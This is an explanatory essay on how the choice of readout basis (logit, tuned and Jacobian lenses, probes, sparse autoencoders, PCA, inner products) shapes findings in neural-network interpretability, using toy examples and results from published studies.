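# How the choice of readout basis can produce apparent findings in interpretability

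## What is a readout basis, and how can it put the answer into a finding?

A readout basis is the set of directions that researchers compare a neural network's internal activity with, to describe it in terms people can understand. That activity consists of lists of numbers. To say that one list stands for Paris, or for a false statement, researchers have to choose what to compare it with, such as the words of the vocabulary, a set of learned features, a label like "true", or the axes along which the numbers vary most. That choice limits what they can find and makes some findings more likely than others. Two much-discussed findings depend on it: that multilingual language models work in English whatever the language of the prompt, and that language models contain something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists posit in the brain. Each may be an accurate description of the models,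 or may result partly from the use of vocabulary words as the readout basis.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation, written h. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which h has 768 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

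Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector at a given layer as the sum of the input token's vector and everything the layers so far have contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Since it has the same number of entries at every layer, any calculation that works on the last layer's activation will also run on one from a middle layer, but the result may not mean the same thing.

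The last step multiplies the final activation, h, by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with h, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The score is large when h points in roughly the same direction as the row, and it also grows with the length of the row.

A single entry of h seldom means much by itself. Most work in the field assumes instead that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the dot product of h with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues list this among the field's unproven hypotheses. They find decent support for the weak version, that some concepts have such directions, and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts do.

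Superposition is the further hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, so a model can represent more than 768 concepts if it can still function with some interference between them. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, though this can also happen in networks with enough dimensions for every concept.

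When there are more directions than dimensions, many different weighted sums of the directions also add up to the same h. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper behind the workspace claim, acknowledges this about its own set of directions, which has one per vocabulary token.

### Four readouts with a common form

A lens describes an intermediate activation h in words by turning it into scores over the vocabulary. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix W_U to h as though h were the final activation. Fitted lenses, such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, first pass h through a map estimated from text.

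A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model trained to rebuild activations using only a few directions at a time from a large learned set. Researchers then name each learned unit, or latent, usually by looking at the passages that activate it most.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a label from h. The researcher chooses the label, for example whether a sentence has a singular or a plural subject. Researchers usually report the probe's accuracy on examples held out from its training.

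Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular axes along which a collection of vectors varies most, and the researcher then tries to interpret the first few. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied PCA to 171 emotion vectors from Google's Gemma-2-27B. The first axis accounted for 26.7% of the variance and correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

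In their basic linear versions these readouts share a form. Each has a list of directions w₁, w₂, … and computes a score for each one,

sᵢ = wᵢ · (Ah + b),

where the matrix A and the vector b do whatever preparation the method calls for. The logit lens leaves A out, a fitted lens estimates it, and PCA uses b to subtract the average. (Lenses also rescale the activation, and a sparse autoencoder sets weak scores to zero.) A reporting rule then turns the scores into something printable. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is typical: it projects a vector from the model Qwen3-4B onto the vocabulary, lists the ten top tokens, and points out that "Nope" or "Wait" and several Chinese words for "but" rank highly. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, a top-ten list keeps about one score in five thousand.

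A toy example shows how the vocabulary rows affect the readout. Suppose the activation is h = (2, 1) and the vocabulary has two words, *cat* with the row (1, 0) and *dog* with the row (0, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, so the readout is *cat*. If we triple the length of the *dog* row to (0, 3), the scores become 2 and 3, and the readout is *dog*, even though h hasn't changed.

The same thing happens in real models. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took an activation from an early training checkpoint of Pythia-1B, at the end of the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The checkpoint's own unembedding matrix scores "is" above "are" for this activation, while the matrix from the end of training scores "are", the correct verb, higher. Across a set of such sentences, the later matrix raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. But accuracy dropped to 0.566 when they rotated the later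 matrix to align as closely as possible with the early one, so the gain depended on how its rows were oriented. They conclude that the readout is part of the measurement in any study of model development that relies on these scores. This seems right, and it also applies to studies of intermediate layers.

### How the answer gets in

A readout can return only what is on its list. If the toy activation has a third entry, h = (2, 1, 9), and both rows have a zero in that place, the scores are still 2 and 1 and the report is still *cat*, although most of the activation is now about something else. The list for a lens is the vocabulary, whose tokens do not match concepts one to one. "Photoperiodism" may be several tokens long, and as Barez and colleagues remark, someone who sees only "photo" in a lens cannot tell which longer word it belongs to. A single token can also have several meanings. *Sparse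 Readout Prism* (2026) gives the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", on which the logit lens scores "bug" above "insect". Every sense of "bug" has the same row of the matrix, so the score alone does not separate the software sense from the animal. A probe has the shortest list. One trained on singular and plural will return one of those two labels for any vector.

The rows of W_U differ in length, as in the toy case, and the differences are systematic. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that rows in OLMo-1B get longer as tokens become more frequent, up to about ten thousand occurrences in their sample of English, then shorter again for the most common tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in GPT-2,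 where tokens the model is unlikely to generate have longer rows. So there is no general rule about which words benefit. A longer row magnifies negative scores as well as positive ones, so its word lands at the top or bottom of the ranking more often. If we add a third word to the toy vocabulary, with a row of length one perpendicular to the other two, and draw h at random with no preferred direction, the tripled *dog* row comes first in about 43% of draws. With equal lengths, it would come first in a third.

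At the last layer none of this is a distortion, because the model's predictions do come from those rows at those lengths. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that models constantly promote a set of frequent tokens, but that these tokens vary with the context and are reasonable to predict. The problem arises when a researcher applies the rows to a middle layer, where the model does not multiply by them. For the English finding, Northeastern's *Week 1*, a university course page on interpretability, raises the possibility that a matrix trained mostly on English might map almost any vector more readily onto English tokens. Researchers can at least limit the effect of length. In one analysis, He and colleagues kept only pairs of answers whose rows differ in length by a factor of at most about 1.65.

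**The fitted map.** Applying a map A to the activation h and scoring the result against W_U gives the same numbers as scoring h against the rows of W_U A, because W_U(Ah) = (W_U A)h. In the toy case, a map that triples the second entry of h has exactly the same effect as tripling the *dog* row. Estimating a map from text therefore creates a new set of rows, which both the text and the training objective can influence. For example, the tuned lens trains its map to reproduce the model's final output, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may hide intermediate steps and show something close to the final answer instead. A map can also learn the task by itself. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) limits its map's capacity to do this by allowing it only to rescale and shift each entry of the activation. The risk is greater with probes, since they learn directly from the labels and a flexible enough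 probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

Once they have the scores, researchers choose which layers, tokens and examples to include in the paper. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between scripts, restricts its lens analysis to the last ten layers, where pieces of romanised words are legible. The paper is open about this restriction and treats the result as a sign of decodability, not as direct causal evidence. But the result excludes layers without legible romanised words.

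Hollowell shows how much selected examples can differ from a count. One figure presents passages, "selected for printability", on which the emotion vectors are strongly active, and the emotional phrases light up. But at least 52% of the vectors peak on tokens that carry no concept, and even in documents that contain the emotion word itself, the peak falls on that word only 6.1% of the time. Selection does little harm when researchers account for it. He and colleagues tried many checkpoints' matrices on the same activations, reported the best one, and called it an upper bound because they had picked it after seeing the scores.

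### What a random vector says

Any list of numbers has a largest entry, so a lens that returns the top token will return one even for a vector with no content. In GPT-2, even the zero vector does not produce a tie, because the final normalisation adds a fixed vector before the multiplication by W_U, and that fixed vector scores some tokens above others. *Backward Lens* (2024) reports that, as a result, vectors of nearly zero length produce tokens that resemble those of the zero vector.

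People can find patterns even in the top tokens of random vectors. Geva and colleagues took vectors that the feed-forward layers add to the residual stream, listed the top thirty tokens for each, and had graduate students name any pattern that covered at least four of them. They did the same for random vectors with matching mean and spread. In GPT-2, the students assigned 37% of the tokens from real vectors to a concept, compared with 16% of those from random vectors. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. These substantial differences support the view that the real vectors carry meaning, especially since patterns of meaning, as opposed to grammar or names, were rare or absent in the random lists. But the students still found roughly one pattern for every two random vectors, so a handful of coherent word lists is weaker evidence of meaning than it appears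 if a paper doesn't compare them with lists from random vectors.

### Decodable, used, or the model's own

"The model represents X" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that X is decodable, meaning that some procedure recovers it from h and does better than the same procedure on a suitable comparison. A lens or a probe can support this claim on its own. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. For example, He and colleagues found that early in Pythia-6.9B's training, by step 512, a probe could tell from the activations with almost perfect accuracy whether the verb should be singular or plural, while the model's own matrix still performed at chance.

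The claim that a model uses X is causal, so the natural test is to change the activation during the forward pass and see whether the output changes accordingly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* finds that function vectors, which push a model towards performing a task when added to its activations, can work where the logit lens does not reveal the right answer. A model can therefore use information that a readout does not show, which makes a blank readout weak evidence that the information is absent.

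The most ambitious claim is that the model itself computes in these directions, and not in others that would describe h equally well. Sometimes the architecture favors particular directions. Inside a feed-forward block, a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which singles out the individual axes as what Barez and colleagues call a privileged basis. In theory, nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream, although *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that found them weakly privileged in practice. The claim that multilingual models work in English is a claim about the model's own basis, because it goes beyond the claim that English words are recoverable from the middle layers. So is part of the workspace claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which argues that its directions interact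 with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do.

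## Which properties of an activation change when the coordinates change?

If we rewrite the activations at one layer in new coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to match, the network's outputs stay the same, but the lengths of the activations and the angles between them may change. A finding that depends on lengths or angles may therefore reflect the choice of coordinates as much as the model. This matters most for claims about the model's own basis.

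### The same scores at different angles

Suppose an invertible matrix A turns every activation h at some layer into h′ = Ah. To keep the scores, we must also change each readout direction w. The right replacement is w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A, because

w′ · h′ = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w · h.

The rows of every weight matrix that reads the activation change by the same rule, and we multiply every matrix that writes to the activation by A.

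For example, the shear A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] adds the second entry of a vector to the first. It changes the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), so their cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, rises from 0 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. In the toy vocabulary, the rows for *cat* and *dog* change from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the activation h = (2, 1) becomes (3, 1). The scores for *cat* and *dog* are still 2 and 1, but the cosine between their rows falls from 0 to −0.71, so words that looked unrelated now look partly opposed.

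Activations and readout directions change differently when the coordinates change, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) apply this to steering, in which researchers add a vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour. If we double all the activations, a steering vector must double to have the same effect, while a probe's direction must halve to give the same score. Under the shear, a steering vector and a probe direction that both start as (0, 1) become (1, 1) and (0, 1) respectively, so their cosine drops from 1 to 0.71. Researchers still compare the two by cosine, or use a probe's weights as a steering vector. Yao and colleagues do not call these practices wrong, but they assume a particular way of measuring angles, and sometimes a particular scale, which papers seldom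 state.

The table below adapts and extends a list by Yao and colleagues. We assume that readout directions and weights are adjusted to match the new coordinates, and we ignore normalisation layers for now.

| Property | Any invertible map | Rotation | Reordering axes and rescaling each by a positive factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and the network's output | Same | Same | Same |
| Rank (number of dimensions the activations span) | Same | Same | Same |
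| Accuracy of the best linear probe, with no penalty on its weights | Same | Same | Same |
| Cosine between two activations | Can change | Same | Same only if all axes rescale equally |
| Length of an activation | Can change | Same | Same only without rescaling |
| Share of variance on each principal component | Can change | Same | Same only if all axes rescale equally |
| Number of zero entries | Can change | Can change | Same |
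| Concept that a single neuron matches | Can change | Can change | Same |

Small choices of method can make a result more dependent on the coordinates. Most researchers train probes with a penalty on large weights, and then only rotations are guaranteed to leave the result unchanged, because other maps can change how large the weights must be to read a given direction. The shear also changes shares of variance. If the activations vary equally in both dimensions, each principal component accounts for 50% of the variance. After the shear, the first accounts for 87%. For the same reason, any figure for the share of variance that a set of word directions explains, including the one in the workspace paper, depends on the coordinates.

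### What normalisation rules out

Only some of the maps in the table give another network of the same design, because a transformer normalises the activation before each block reads the residual stream. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to its length. (It also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, but we can move the gains into the next matrix.) A rotation preserves length, so the division doesn't change. The shear stretches (0, 1) by 41% and doesn't stretch (1, 0), so the network would divide the two by different amounts, and no single adjustment to the next matrix could correct for both. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling are exact symmetries. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries. This singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so only rotations that keep that direction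 in place are exact.

This gives us some reason to use the ordinary cosine in the residual stream, but there is much less reason to use it inside attention. An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at others, and the queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. If we apply the shear to the keys and its inverse transpose to the queries, the model computes exactly what it did before. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. In those models we can only rotate and rescale each pair separately, but this can still change the cosines.

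Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys based on the cosines between them. With two sets of weights that compute the same function, KeyDiff can discard the keys of different tokens. They dispute that the geometry of the keys explains why KeyDiff works, but not that it works. They suggest measuring the distance between two keys by the average squared change in the attention score when one replaces the other. This distance is the same in all equivalent coordinates.

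Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that the angles in it are real. But the finding is then about those weights, so researchers should check it on other training runs before they generalise.

### Are single neurons special?

Even where rotation is an exact symmetry, training could line up concepts with particular axes. Researchers usually check this with a random-rotation test, in which they rotate the activations at random, repeat the measurement and see whether the original axes did better than the rotated ones.

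The argument began with image classifiers. Researchers interpreted a unit by looking at the images that activated it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did the same for random directions in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a photograph classifier. The images for a random direction also shared a feature, such as a stroke of a certain shape, and looked as coherent as those for a single unit. They concluded that the axes are no better than random directions for inspecting a network. But they judged coherence by eye and gave no counts. People find patterns easily, as Geva and colleagues' students did in the top tokens of random vectors.

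In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that units detect instead of judging the units by eye. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours to kinds of scene. For each unit, they compared the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% with the regions labelled with a concept. The unit counted as a detector for that concept if the shared area was more than 4% of the total area the two covered. They then randomly rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, although a later layer could undo the rotation and classify every image as before. Partial rotations reduced the number less. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports significant drops in two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on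 objects.

The two results are compatible, because a random direction can favour images that look alike without matching any concept on the list. The count is the stronger evidence, but it has its own readout basis, because every concept on the list corresponds to an English word. The 80% drop is therefore in matches to things English has words for. AlexNet also applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which is a reason to expect it to have special axes.

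### Privileged axes in the residual stream

No such function acts on the residual stream, yet in large language models some of its coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2023). They measured kurtosis, which is how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If concepts lie along random directions, the entries of an activation should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations.

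They then ruled out possible causes. Models using a version of LayerNorm that treats all axes alike produced values just as extreme. Rotating all the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not depend on its particular axes. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers performed as well as the original. When all the layers shared one rotation, the extreme values appeared in the layers' coordinates, not the stream's.

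The remaining explanation was the optimiser, Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the stored axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the privileged basis to Adam, but a follow-up on the forum LessWrong supports them. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a model of 12 million parameters had no privileged basis when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

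An axis can have extreme values without being meaningful. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual axes in 12 language models are meaningful. For each target, such as a unit in another model or a label for correct grammar, they found the single axis that correlated with it best on one set of examples, then measured that axis's correlation on other examples. When the targets were units in another model, the correlation averaged 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. They also had higher correlations on average for grammar, word meaning and brain scans of people reading the same sentences.

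A rotation optimised for the target did much better than the original axes across models and linguistic features, so most of the relevant structure doesn't line up with single axes. The advantage of the original axes seems to come mainly from training. In Pythia models, it grew during training from 0.003 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) to 0.014.

Models can also learn to work in axes that an experimenter chooses. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) inserted a fixed rotation partway through small 12-layer language models before training them. Across 25 runs with thirteen different rotations, the models reached the same quality. Two ordinary models with different random seeds represented their concepts in sets of directions about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated sets would be. A label on one axis of the residual stream may be accurate for that model, but it is weak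 evidence about how language models in general organise information.

### Neurons against learned dictionaries

If neurons line up with concepts only partly, people may find a learned set of directions easier to understand. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) tested this with 481 online participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine images for contrast, and two new images. The participant had to pick the new image that also activated the unit, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

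Some participants saw only neurons and others only dictionary directions. To get each dictionary direction, the researchers took the 300 images that most activated a neuron and factored the whole layer's activations on those images into ten nonnegative directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes succeed just by noticing that the contrast images showed a different kind of thing, such as monkeys. The later experiments matched the contrast images by subject matter.

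| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched contrast images | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched contrast images | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The choice of basis also affected which model seemed easier to interpret. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 with dictionary directions, but the two did not differ significantly with neurons, and earlier work based on neurons had found VGG16 easier. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, since its dictionary directions spread over more neurons. If so, testing only its neurons would understate how interpretable it is.

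This is good evidence that people recognise patterns more reliably in the dictionary directions, but weaker evidence that the models compute in them. The classifiers' outputs were about equally sensitive to both kinds of direction in ResNet50, and slightly more sensitive to the dictionary's in VGG16. No participants saw random directions, so we don't know how either set compares with those. The dictionary also benefited from selection, because the researchers fitted ten directions for each neuron and kept one. They also acknowledge that matching the contrast images only partly removed the shortcut.

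### Choosing an inner product

We need an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, to measure angles and lengths. The dot product is the default, but a model's output probabilities give no reason to prefer it, because they depend on the products of activations with readout directions and not on the products of two readout directions.

In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed choosing the rule by meaning. Under their causal inner product, two concepts have perpendicular directions whenever they can vary independently, as language and sex do in *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reviews the proposal. In its concrete form, the product of two readout directions u and v is

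⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rows of the unembedding matrix W_U. This amounts to a change of coordinates. We multiply the rows by Σ^(−1/2), which makes them vary equally in every direction, multiply the activations by Σ^(1/2), and then use the ordinary dot product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a change leaves the output probabilities as they were.

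The rule is attractive because it also converts readout directions into steering directions, which deals with the mismatch that Yao and colleagues describe. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), Park and colleagues showed that many concepts in LLaMA-2 have linear representations that work for both reading and steering.

However, perpendicular directions are poor evidence that the rule has captured meaning, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.016 in size. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this objection to later work by Park and colleagues on categories and hierarchies of concepts, which found that categories of animals form a simplex, the general version of a triangle. The LessWrong version of the critique shows that random sets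 of words do too, and that an untrained unembedding matrix has this geometry after the same rescaling. The causal inner product may still be a sensible choice, but the case for it has to rest on how well it predicts the effects of steering.

Anyone who uses cosine similarity makes the same choice, usually without noticing. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, and a user has the vector (2, 1). The scores are 3 and 1. If we triple the first entry of every item's vector and divide the first entry of every user's vector by three, the scores don't change, but the item vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8.

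Whether training fixes the scale of each coordinate depends on how it penalises large weights. Steck and colleagues proved that a penalty on the product of the user and item matrices does not fix the scale. In an extreme case, one choice of scale gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Penalising each matrix separately does fix the scale, but nobody knows whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity. The proofs cover only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse. They recommend training on cosine similarity directly, or comparing items by the model's predictions instead of its internal vectors. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a way to check whether cosine is reliable for text encoders.

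### Why linear readouts work at all

Lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders all start from dot products, and it isn't obvious why dot products should recover anything from a deep nonlinear network. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture makes this possible. A transformer's output layer is linear, and so is the step in each attention head that moves information between positions. Information that passes through these steps must be in a form that a linear map can extract.

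Saurez and colleagues' theorem is about features that have the same value in more than one context and can be recovered in every context by the same weighted sum of the output scores. Taking this sum is equivalent to reading the activation h along a single direction, w. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, w · h must be the same in both, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. They conclude that the information about the feature lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context.

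The definition of a feature already includes linear recoverability, so the theorem can't explain why so many features are linearly recoverable. The theorem also determines a direction for reading out the feature, but not one for steering. Let w = (1, 0) be the readout direction and h = (2, 1) the activation. The part of h that carries the feature could be (2, 0), with (0, 1) left over, or (2, 5), with (0, −4) left over, since both parts have a dot product of 2 with w. To prefer (2, 0), we have to assume that the part carrying the feature is perpendicular to the remainder, and which vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates.

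The experiment by Saurez and colleagues is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. In some runs the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In others the model arranged the numbers in a circle, as earlier researchers had found in similar tasks, and the probe succeeded. A nonlinear output layer therefore permits representations that a linear probe can't read. This suggests that linear probes usually work partly because the output layer is linear. But this is only one small task, and other researchers give more weight to the training process. Saurez and colleagues also exclude features that act through nonlinear routes, such as matching queries with keys.

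Linear decodability seems to depend less on the choice of coordinates than cosine similarity does. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a 2024 theorem about models that give the same output probabilities. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds in all of these models or in none of them, so whether it holds doesn't depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights training found.

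## What do the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses each assume?

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all end with the model's own final steps: normalisation (written norm), multiplication by W_U, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. They differ in what they do to the activation h before these steps. The logit lens leaves it unchanged, the tuned lens applies a map trained to predict the model's output, and the Jacobian lens applies a map built from derivatives. Each choice assumes something about how a middle layer relates to the last one, so the lenses can produce different words from the same activation.

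### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the last steps directly to the middle activation:

softmax(W_U norm(h)).

In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the top tokens tended to go from nonsense in the earliest layers to words of the right type, and then to good guesses. For example, after "model with 175", the lens gave "million" partway through the network. The next word in the text is "billion", but the model's final prediction was a comma.

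*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) writes the final activation as the intermediate activation h plus everything the remaining layers add to it. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it works only if h already represents each concept along the same direction as the last layer does.

The toy vocabulary, with the rows (1, 0) for *cat* and (0, 1) for *dog*, shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the final activation is (2, 1), so the model predicts *cat*, but a middle layer holds the same information turned by 90 degrees, as (−1, 2). The logit lens scores *cat* at −1 and *dog* at 2, and gives *dog*. Nothing has gone wrong in the model, since a later layer turns the vector back. (The trouble comes from layers that use different coordinates from one another, since rotating the whole residual stream would do no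 harm.)

*interpreting GPT* acknowledges that a model could work like this, and gives two reasons why GPT-2 mostly doesn't. First, each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector stays the same unless a layer changes it. Second, training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons make shared coordinates likely but don't guarantee them. The post also warns that the activations probably contain other information that token scores don't show.

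### Drift and token bias

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues reported that the logit lens, which had worked well on GPT-2, worked poorly on several other open models of the time, including BLOOM, GPT-Neo and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and OPT, the lens's top token was often the current input token at more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21.

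One cause they identified is representational drift. They compared the covariance matrices of the activations, which record how the entries vary together, at different layers of Pythia-12B. Matrices from layers further apart were less similar, and the covariance often changed sharply at the last layer. Two activation entries with extreme values appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison, but the drift remained after they removed those entries.

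The lens was also biased towards certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. An unbiased lens would give matching averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, so the lens gave the tokens the model predicts roughly 1/16 to 1/32 of the probability they should have had. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different sizes, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

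Numbers like these matter for any claim that certain words, such as English ones, dominate the middle layers. If a lens favours some tokens on all text, finding them on a particular prompt is weak evidence until someone compares the result with the lens's average output.

Newer models don't all behave alike either, although the main evidence is indirect. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa, a method meant to make models more truthful. DoLa uses the logit lens to get probabilities from an earlier layer, then favours tokens whose probability has risen by the last layer. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32%. It did little for most of the ten models tested, and it lowered Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 44% to 39%.

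Da Silva and colleagues looked at the lens's probabilities layer by layer and found that correct and incorrect answers both stayed low, then rose sharply at the same layer. They fault the assumption that factual knowledge develops gradually across layers. They may be right, but drift in the model's coordinates from layer to layer would produce the same pattern. If the coordinates match those of the last layer only near the end, every answer will seem to arrive late.

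### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution was to learn a correction for each layer:

softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b)).

The matrix A can rotate and stretch h and mix its entries, and b is a constant vector. Training starts from the logit lens, with A as the identity matrix, and adjusts A and b on ordinary text to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the target is the model's own output and not the correct next word, learning facts that the model doesn't know would not improve the match.

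The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens in every model family tested, and with far less token bias. A map trained at one layer usually worked at nearby layers too. It did worse at layers whose covariance was less similar (similarity and loss of performance had a correlation of −0.78), which supports the idea that drift was part of the problem.

These results show that the tuned lens is good at predicting the output, but researchers often want to know what the model is computing partway through, which a good prediction doesn't always reveal. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where none of them gave meaningful words. The tuned lens still predicted the output best, but its directions were almost the same as the logit lens's, with a cosine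 of about 0.9. When they removed the constant b, the two lenses gave nearly identical probabilities.

So in those layers the tuned lens's advantage came from a correction that is the same for every prompt. Such a correction can greatly improve predictions, for example by making common words more likely, without using any information from the activation. A good score in the early layers therefore doesn't show that the model has begun to form a prediction.

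### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

In later layers the tuned lens does use the activation, but Gurnee and colleagues describe it as skipping ahead to the output. On one of their prompts, the model has to identify Mars in order to answer "red". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". On another prompt, which contains a face drawn in keyboard characters, the tuned lens predicts whitespace.

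For example, suppose one entry x of a middle activation is 1 when the model has identified Mars and 0 otherwise. The residual stream carries x to the last layer, where it becomes the score for *Mars*. On the way, a later layer adds 3 to the score for *red* if x is above 0.5. When x is 1, the final scores are therefore 1 for *Mars* and 3 for *red*. A straight line fitted to these cases multiplies x by 1 to get the *Mars* score and by 3 to get the *red* score, so the lens gives *red* at the middle layer, before the model has computed the colour.

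The tuned lens's fit is correct for its training objective, but it describes what can be inferred from the activation given what the model usually does next. If a tuned lens shows the answer at layer 20, the model may have computed the answer by then, or it may have computed only something that leads to it, and the lens's output doesn't distinguish between the two.

The contrast looks sharper when researchers print only the top token. Gurnee and colleagues note that "Mars" appears further down the tuned lens's list in some layers, below predictions of the output.

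### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the trained map with an average of derivatives:

softmax(W_U norm(Jh)), where J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t.

J describes how, on average, a small change in h affects the final activations. A change at token position t passes through the remaining layers and, because of attention, also affects later positions. For position t and each later position t′, the derivatives of every entry of the final activation with respect to every entry of h form a matrix called the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens to get one matrix J per layer. If J is the identity matrix, the formula is the logit lens.

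Like the tuned lens, J can undo a rotation. In the *cat* and *dog* example, it turns (−1, 2) back into (2, 1), and the Jacobian lens correctly gives *cat*.

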